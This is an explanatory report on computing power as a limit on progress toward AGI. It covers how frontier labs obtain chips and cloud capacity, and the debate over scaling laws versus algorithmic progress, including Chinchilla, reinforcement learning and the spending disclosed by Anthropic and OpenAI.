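# Computing power as the limiting resource for AGI, and AI labs' dependence on cloud providers

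## What is AI compute, and how does a lab get it?

Compute is the computing power needed to build and run artificial intelligence. People measure it in arithmetic operations, specialised chips or money. Building a leading general-purpose AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it for compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review advised by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

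The firms that build the most capable models are called frontier labs. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Several of them openly aim to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. OpenAI and Anthropic run almost entirely on other companies' machines. Some of those companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also invest in the labs and sell competing AI products.

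### Operations, chips and clusters

The smallest unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. An AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, and both training and running it are essentially multiplication and addition. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make one model. Chip speed is the number of FLOP a chip can perform per second (FLOP/s).

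An AI chip does thousands of simple calculations at once, whereas an ordinary processor is more flexible but does only a few at a time. The most common kind of AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was originally made to draw video-game images. Nvidia dominates the GPU market, and its H100 model has become the standard against which other chips are compared. Google designs its own alternative, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Amazon has Trainium, which it rents out through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In a joint announcement with Anthropic, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, promotes Trainium as much cheaper for customers. Anthropic uses all three kinds of chip for Claude and matches each job to the kind that suits it.

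An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and about twice as many on cruder 8-bit numbers. Suppose a lab wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. That is a large run: Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and computing, puts GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, at between 1 and 5 × 10^25. Suppose also that the lab has 100,000 H100s and gets 40% of their top speed out of them. Then:

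time = 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A single H100 at the same utilisation would need almost 8,000 years, or about 69 million hours, to complete the run. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical rental price in 2024, the run would cost about $140 million.

The 40% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. In each step of training, every chip runs a different batch of text through the model and works out how the weights should change to reduce the errors. The chips then have to combine their results, because all of them must start the next step from the same updated weights. The weights of the largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a part, and intermediate results travel between chips many times within one step. While a chip waits for data it does no arithmetic, but the lab still pays for that time.

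So the links between chips matter nearly as much as the chips. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has the same top speed but slower memory and connections. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) therefore assume that developers get only 15% to 35% of its top speed. At 25%, the imaginary run would last 46 days.

A cluster is a group of chips linked fast enough to work on one job. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s, and in late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000. Epoch AI estimates, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have also been finding ways to spread a job over several sites, which has somewhat reduced many projects' need for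 one huge installation.

### Training, experiments and inference

Labs use compute for final training runs, research experiments, and inference. The final training run produces the model that the lab releases. It includes pre-training on a huge body of text and other data, then post-training, which refines the result, often by reinforcement learning (the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts). Research experiments come before the final run and include trial runs at various sizes, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. Inference is running a finished model, for customers or for the lab's own staff.

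Public discussion mostly concerns the final training run, which accounts for only a small part of a lab's compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that went to the final runs of released models. Inference cost another $1.8 billion. The OpenAI figures are approximate because they rest partly on documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, with a projection for the last quarter. But two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and the same calculation puts the share spent on final runs at 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai. Experiments use so much compute because labs need large test runs to find out whether a new method still works at scale.

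These are shares of spending. The final run's share of FLOP is probably larger, because experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting, and use chips less efficiently.

More recent figures come from Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion and free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The remainder, at least $5.9 billion, paid for training, research and the company's own use of Claude, but Anthropic does not publish the split among them.

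These uses also overlap. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, since the model has to produce many attempts before training can reward any of them. Newer "reasoning" models use more compute per question because they work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The same chips can often do any of this work, and Anthropic, for example, treats its fleet as one shared pool. Growth in demand for a lab's products can therefore leave less compute for its research.

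### H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Labs use different chips, so a plain count of chips would mislead. Epoch AI instead converts every fleet into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's top speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which does about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An Amazon Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100. The measure leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two fleets with the same score can train a model at quite different speeds.

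Companies often announce capacity in gigawatts instead. One reason is that developers rarely disclose which chips they have but are willing to disclose their electricity use. Power also limits how many chips a site can run, whatever the budget for chips. The amount of computing a gigawatt supports depends on the hardware, as the following figures show. They are derived from estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server and other computing equipment.

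| Chip | Power per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | about 690,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 (newer generation) | 2,090 W | 2.53 | about 1.2 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | about 750,000 |

A gigawatt corresponded to roughly 945,000 H100-equivalents for the mix of Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025. The 100,000 H100s in the worked example would draw about 145 megawatts. Some capacity figures cover only the computing equipment, while others cover the whole building, including its cooling, and can be 10% to 70% higher. Because of this ambiguity and uncertainty about the chip mix, OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts could mean 1.25 million or 2.2 million H100-equivalents.

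### From chip designer to lab

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design chips but do not manufacture them. They depend on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits, and on a few memory makers, mainly in South Korea, for the fast memory beside each processor. Other firms assemble the chips into servers, which go into a data centre, a building with cooling, network cables and a very large electricity connection. A cloud provider runs the machines and rents their computing power to the lab. The largest cloud and internet companies with their own data-centre fleets (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) are known as hyperscalers.

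Some companies handle several steps in the supply chain themselves. Google designs TPUs, owns data centres, sells cloud services and runs a frontier lab. Others depend on a partner at every step. Anthropic has a contract worth about $41.3 billion with Lambda, a smaller cloud company. Either side may cancel $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on the building in time.

Getting compute takes a long time. Epoch AI assumes that chips are running six weeks to six months after Nvidia books their sale. The lab has to commit well before that. Anthropic says it bought the capacity behind its 2026 revenue 12 to 18 months ahead, so it had to guess its needs before it knew its sales.

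### Renting, receiving and owning

Most independent labs rent their compute. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, the big labs rent "bare metal" machines wholesale and run their own software on them, whereas start-ups and universities tend to rent clusters that the provider manages. Renting spares a lab the cost of building data centers and lets it grow faster than it could with its own money. But someone else owns the machines and often has the right to the next batch.

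In a looser arrangement, a cloud provider runs the lab's model on its own machines and sells access to its customers. Amazon does this with Claude, and Microsoft does it with OpenAI's models. The lab may earn money from that capacity but may not be able to use it for research.

A lab inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind or Meta Superintelligence Labs, gets its compute from the parent. These labs save a lot by not paying an outside provider's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that an H100-equivalent costs Google under $1 an hour, less than half of Epoch's assumed cost for Nvidia capacity on the cloud. But the labs must compete for chips with the rest of the company. Google said that about half its AI compute served its cloud business in 2025, and that half includes machines it rents to Anthropic, a rival of DeepMind. Meta needs a large share of its chips to choose the posts and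 ads its users see.

Owning data centres is the rarest way for a lab to get compute. The clearest example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which did most of its work in its own Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. It has since become part of SpaceX, so it now looks more like a lab with a parent company. It has also become a supplier of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes xAI's agreement to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and Epoch AI has since listed Google as another SpaceX customer.

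Labs mix these forms. Anthropic's costs include cloud fees, rented data-centre space, equipment leases and energy bills (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). It leases TPU equipment from the chip company Broadcom for five years at a time, has agreed to buy hardware from AMD, and plans data centres of its own (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). A company can own its chips and rent the building that houses them, or own the building and rent the chips, so labs that "own" their compute can have quite different degrees of control over it.

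### Binding constraints

A bakery with flour for 100 loaves a day, enough staff to shape 60, and an oven that bakes 40 can make only 40. More flour or another baker wouldn't increase output, but a bigger oven would, up to 60 loaves, at which point the staff become the limit. The oven is the binding constraint, meaning the input that would raise output most if the bakery had a little more of it and the same amount of everything else.

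Real businesses are seldom so clear-cut, because one input can partly replace another. A baker who finds a recipe that bakes in half the time can make twice as much with the same oven. In AI, the counterpart of a faster recipe is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same ability with less compute. When inputs can partly replace each other, several can limit output at once, so it is useful to ask how much extra output an increase in each would provide.

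Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more of Claude than its compute could supply. In the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), it bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts at prices well above its long-term ones, and this was the main reason it returned to an operating loss. A company that pays such a premium for compute is probably short of it. But the shortage Anthropic describes is in serving customers, and compute may not be what limits a lab's research on better models.

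## Why do many researchers expect more compute to lead to AGI?

Labs spend so much of their compute on training and research partly because many of their researchers accept some version of the scaling hypothesis. This is the view that AGI will come mostly from running fairly simple learning methods on far more compute, without any deep new theory of how minds work. The same belief sent OpenAI, which started as a non-profit, looking for outside capital. The argument goes roughly like this:

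1. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error, by an amount researchers can forecast.
2. A model with lower prediction error has broader abilities, including some that nobody specifically trained into it.
3. Compute can go on growing for long enough to make the error very low.
4. So AGI is largely a matter of scale.

Researchers have thoroughly tested the link between compute and prediction error, but the link between prediction error and general ability is much less certain. Most of the disagreement is over this second link.

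### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use a lot of computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He wrote it a year before the best-known scaling laws for language models appeared. One of his examples was the program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching very deeply, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what good players understand about chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning through self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods were beating systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract as early as the 1970s.

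Sutton argues that the available compute barely changes during a single research project, so the quickest way to improve a system is to build in human knowledge. Over a longer period, the price of computation falls exponentially, and methods that can use the extra compute overtake the hand-built ones.

Sutton's argument generalizes from a handful of cases, and it has no formula for estimating how much compute a particular ability needs. It also fits language models slightly awkwardly. Sutton wanted systems that can discover things as people do, and warned against building in what people have already discovered. Training a model on trillions of words of human writing arguably builds in those discoveries.

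### How compute lowers prediction error

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The standard measure of its error is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of 1.39. The loss would be 0.69 at a probability of 1/2, and 0 for a perfect predictor.

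Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between about a thousand and a billion parameters (another word for weights) and measured how the loss changed. Given enough text and a well-chosen model size, it followed a power law in the training compute C:

loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the model's vocabulary. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The model's shape, such as its number of layers, made very little difference by comparison. Labs could therefore forecast the loss of an expensive run from small, cheap ones, and size seemed to matter more than clever design.

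The exponent is small, however, so doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 3% (2^−0.05 ≈ 0.966). Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

A 3% cut in loss can matter more than it sounds. Loss is an average per token, so small differences compound over a long passage. If the loss falls by 0.05, the probability that the model gives to a typical 100-token passage rises by a factor of e^5, or nearly 150. Some of the loss is also unavoidable, because nobody could predict human writing perfectly, so a 3% cut in the total is a larger percentage cut in the part that a better model could avoid. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the top of the range they tested, though they expected the loss curve to flatten before reaching zero.

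### What 10^26 operations buy

The compute for a pre-training run is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, which makes six.

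A lab with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues favoured the bigger model. Their results implied that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of very large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

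Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned it. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

In the formula for a language model's error, E is the unpredictability of the text itself, the N term is the error from having too few parameters, and the D term is the error from training on too few tokens. If a lab uses all its compute to increase N, the D term stays large, so it does best to shrink both terms together. The fitted formula implied that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion.

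Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different answer partly because of how they measured short runs. They used the same training schedule for every model and used the loss partway through to estimate the results of shorter runs, which made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. Many of their models were also much smaller.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, but it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 300 billion. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb.

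Applying the rule to the run of 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy 100,000 H100s for about a month, means replacing D with 20N:

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N = √(10^26 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.91 × 10^12

The result is a model with about 0.9 trillion parameters that trains on about 18 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues project similar figures for a one-trillion-parameter model, 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and 21.2 trillion tokens. Because compute rises with the square of the parameter count, ten times the compute trains a model only about 3.2 times as large, on about 3.2 times as much text.

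The rule is rough. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, found the fitted values to be less certain than Hoffmann and colleagues had reported. The rule also gives the lowest loss for a training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Larger models cost more to run, so a lab with many users may do better with a smaller model trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter.

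### How fast training compute grows

Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Under the 20-token rule, that growth requires about 2.2 times as much text each year (the square root of five). Training datasets have grown slightly faster, about 2.5 times a year.

The table combines that growth rate with the exponent from Kaplan and colleagues. It doesn't account for better methods, which lower the loss further, or for the floor E, which makes the curve flatten sooner.

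| Increase in training compute | Time needed at fivefold a year | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 3% |
| 5 times | 1 year | 8% |
| 125 times | 3 years | 21% |
| 3,000 times | 5 years | 33% |
| 1 million times | 8.6 years | 50% |

The forecasts behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggest that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 before hitting hard limits on energy, chips or data. If the trend of fivefold growth per year continued, the increase would be nearer 3,000-fold. Funding may run out first, since the next generation of training runs could cost $1 billion to $10 billion each. Regular trends do sometimes stop. For its scenario in which AI progress stalls, the OECD uses the analogy of passenger aircraft, whose speed climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

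The fivefold figure describes the biggest runs, but a leading model does not always need a run that large. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far fewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, 2026).

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

By the end of 2024, bigger pre-training runs had begun to look like poor value. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024) describes press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large runs. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was widely seen as a letdown. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, the first such decrease between main GPT releases.

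Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) gives two explanations, other than a failure of scaling, for the absence of much larger models. One is that OpenAI didn't have enough chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that it had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP, the next step on the old trend, would need at least 200,000 and probably more. That would have occupied about half its GPUs for three months, leaving fewer for customers and experiments. The other is that labs had found more efficient ways to turn compute into ability, chiefly reinforcement learning and letting models think for longer.

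Sholto Douglas, who worked on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025) that the technique had "finally worked" in language models, given the right feedback. Labs can continue this kind of training as long as they have problems for the model to attempt and a way to mark its answers, so it gives them another way to use compute after pre-training ends.

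Models can improve even when their pre-training loss barely changes. IT之家 reports that Jared Kaplan, lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models with nearly the same pre-training loss on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3, a later reasoning model, has 0.902. They scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had almost the same loss, and scored 130, 133 and 140. Pre-training can't explain these gains, but the figures don't separate the effect of extra compute from that of better methods, and o1 and o3 also think for longer when they answer.

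The industry-wide trend supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, warns against reading too much into such comparisons. No measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does, so a gain of 14 points is not necessarily more than twice the improvement of a gain of 6.

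Compute can also improve an AI's performance after training. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents increasingly large token budgets for the same tasks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On a set of hacking exercises, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the longest tasks that the newest models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Twenty times the compute therefore let the models complete tasks seven times as long, a much better return than the loss exponent might lead one to expect, though task length and loss are very different measures.

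Training compute and answer-time compute seem to reinforce each other. In AISI's tests, newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones did. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from controlled runs at Apple, where extra attempts at a coding problem helped more if the model had been trained with more compute. A bigger model can even be cheaper to use. Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, points out in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* (2026) that a large model may reach an equally good answer in far fewer tokens than a small one.

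### Does lower loss bring general ability?

One plausible reason is that training on all kinds of text rewards all kinds of skill. For example, predicting the next line of a proof is easier for a system that can do the mathematics, and predicting the output of a program is easier for one that can work out what the program does.

The best current evidence comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the loss of several models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI then developed through reinforcement learning. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year, and it began to get groundbreaking results when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76.

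But people worked out which abilities go with which loss only after the models existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the labs, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted this, as the blogger thezvi records in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, either. Pachocki suggests that near the minimum, small improvements in loss will bring larger leaps in ability. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a slowing loss curve could mean either that scaling is failing or that it is close to succeeding.

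Loss alone also ranks models badly. In Jared Kaplan's figures, GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876, clearly better than o3's, yet it scores 137 on the index and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 does score 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 therefore did gain ability along with its lower loss, although critics took it as proof that pre-training had stopped working. This is only one pair of models, and they may differ in other ways.

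Predicting a model's score on a particular test is harder than predicting its loss, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed one reason why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* For each question in a multiple-choice test, they measured how closely a model's result tracked its training compute. When the result was the log-probability the model gave to the correct answer, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. When they considered only how the model divided its probability among the answers offered, the share fell to 40%, and it fell again when they marked each answer right or wrong. To get a question right, a model has to give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones offered, and the probabilities of those wrong answers fluctuate as models grow.

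Other work confirms that ability doesn't improve evenly as loss falls. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models trained on the same collection of text have similar abilities when their loss is equal, even if their designs differ. But the relationship between loss and ability varies widely between tasks. With scale, performance improves on some tasks, levels off on others and worsens on a few, as Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) also report in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*.

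Uneven progress can still be predictable, though. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a power law directly from training compute to test accuracy, without using loss. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit, and missed by an average of only about 2 percentage points across twelve benchmarks. The largest of these runs used about 2,500 times less compute than a 10^26 FLOP run, so the result is encouraging for forecasting but gives little evidence about abilities that first appear at the frontier.

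*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of publicly available models to estimate, for each amount of pre-training compute, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, this limit is 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. On four of six benchmarks, limits estimated from older models also held for newer ones, to within 2%. Compute seems to set a fairly firm limit on some tasks, mostly those that depend on knowledge or language understanding. In mathematics, the limit kept rising while compute stayed the same, apparently because methods improved.

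### The case against scale alone

Some researchers think present methods will level off short of AGI, however much compute they get. Their best current argument is that the recent gains came from reinforcement learning and long thinking, which work well when the answer can be checked, as with a proof or a program that has tests. Much intellectual work can't be checked this way. It may take years to find out whether a legal strategy or a business plan worked, and even then people will disagree about why.

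Most research on reasoning techniques still concerns mathematics and programming, so it is uncertain how far their gains carry over to other fields. Douglas's claim that reinforcement learning had worked covered competitive programming and mathematics. AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual token budget on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, and suggests that extra compute helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Critics also argue that scaling may not give models some abilities at all, such as learning new skills on the job and remembering them.

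Defenders of scaling can reply that pre-training can use any text and so needs no checker, and that it has started to produce gains again. OpenAI's pre-training loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but it has fallen sharply since GPT-5.3. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. This is a good answer to the claim that pre-training is finished, but a weaker one to the worry about tasks that nobody can check, because the most striking results so far are in mathematics, where checking is comparatively easy.

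Another reply accepts that something is missing and expects AI to help find it. If scaling produces systems that excel at mathematics and programming, they can work on better training methods, including methods for learning on the job. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pre-training is conceivable as early as 2027. There are signs that AI is already speeding up this research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that most of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. On this argument, scaling only has to produce a good AI researcher, and better methods would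 then lead to AGI.

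## Is compute the resource that limits progress, or are algorithms?

AI systems could search for the training methods that scale alone may not supply. Adding more of these AI researchers would speed up work on ideas that need only thought, but the supply of chips would limit progress on ideas that need large experiments.

The limit also depends on how a lab uses its chips. Customers' requests need computing power the moment they arrive. A final training run combines chips with methods the lab already has. The lab finds new methods through experiments, and people disagree most about which resource limits this work.

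### Serving customers

Compute is plainly short, at least at Anthropic. The company is about to sell shares, so it has reason to say that demand exceeds its capacity, but it also paid a premium for short-term contracts, which suggests that the shortage is real. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

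Still, the shortage is partly Anthropic's choice. In the first half of 2026, paying customers accounted for about 27% of its compute spending and free users for at most 7%, which left about two thirds for training, research and its own use of Claude. Since all its chips are in one pool, Anthropic could have served more customers by doing less research. Its decision not to suggests its managers think an extra chip is worth at least as much in development as in serving customers.

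Better methods also increase serving capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This gain was large, but the added compute contributed more, and a lab can't improve its software immediately when demand grows faster than it expected.

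### Training a model

Researchers usually put compute and methods on one scale. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the compute, the lab has in effect doubled its compute. So

effective compute = A × C

where C is the actual training compute and A measures how good the methods are. In this formula, a 10% rise in A is worth exactly as much as a 10% rise in C. Neither is the binding constraint in itself, and the practical question is how fast each one grows and what it costs to raise it.

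Estimates of the growth of A vary a lot. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and others found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold.

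The sixfold figure needed a way to compare models that had never taken the same tests. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and gave each model one number for ability and each benchmark one for difficulty. They then fitted

score = S(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where S is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it doesn't presuppose that either one matters. Once all the models are on one scale, it is possible to see how much less compute a later model needed to match an earlier one.

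One number can't capture everything a model does. Claude models, for example, scored better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The yearly rate also depends on which model is used for comparison. If the first model to reach some level did so with a lot of compute and mediocre methods, its successors will look extremely efficient.

The table compares the three estimates with the fivefold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the two factors multiply.

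| Yearly growth of A | Yearly growth of effective compute | Share due to methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 12.5 times | 36% |
| 3.5 times | 17.5 times | 44% |
| 6 times | 30 times | 53% |

On any of these estimates, compute and better methods both contribute a great deal. Some people in the field put the share from methods higher still. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* suggests 60% or 80%, which would require methods to improve more than sixfold a year or compute to grow less than fivefold.

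### Anthropic's smaller training runs

The strongest recent evidence for algorithms is that most of 2026's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026), and some of them set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling laws paper, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that many recent gains came from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). If outsiders have also overestimated the compute of other recent models, studies that rely on their estimates have understated how fast algorithms improve.

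*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. But the figure describes most of the released models, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more. It therefore does not show that the best Claude of 2026 was a small run.

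Kaplan found gains in ability at nearly constant pre-training loss, but these support the same case less clearly because they probably came from reinforcement learning, which is a method that also uses compute. The scores also come from different evaluation settings, and OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so comparisons between the two companies are weak.

Kaplan nevertheless calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Anthropic's accounts help explain how both statements can be true. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on development compute in the first half of 2026, enough for about 40 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at 2024 rental prices. A company whose training runs are mostly smaller than that must be spending most of the money on something else.

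### Methods that pay off only at scale

The formula A × C assumes that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor, however much compute a developer has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by retraining modern language models with older components.

In the study, a new method has a gain of f(C) at compute C if it needs C ÷ f(C) compute to perform as well as the old method does with C. The study changed one component of a small model at a time, such as the optimiser that adjusts the weights or the way the model represents word order. Most changes brought a gain below 2, and all of them together, including the switch to the modern architecture, brought a gain of 7.9 at the scale of the test. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7,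 so the improvements overlap.

Next they trained models at a range of sizes to see whether the gains grew. For most components they didn't, but they did for the Transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use. It replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute of the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times to reach a harder one. The gap was about 77 times when extrapolated to the compute that labs used in 2017, and it kept widening as training runs grew.

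The other gain that grew with scale came from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' rule for model size with the Chinchilla rule, which uses more training text relative to model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published formulas instead of running the experiment. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. The Transformer accounts for 352-fold and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold, together 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. All other improvements contribute a combined factor of about 2.6.

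The reconstruction extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest models had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. It also assumes that labs followed the old advice until 2022 and the new advice afterwards, which Gundlach and colleagues admit is unclear for many models. It stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, so it doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning that Kaplan describes.

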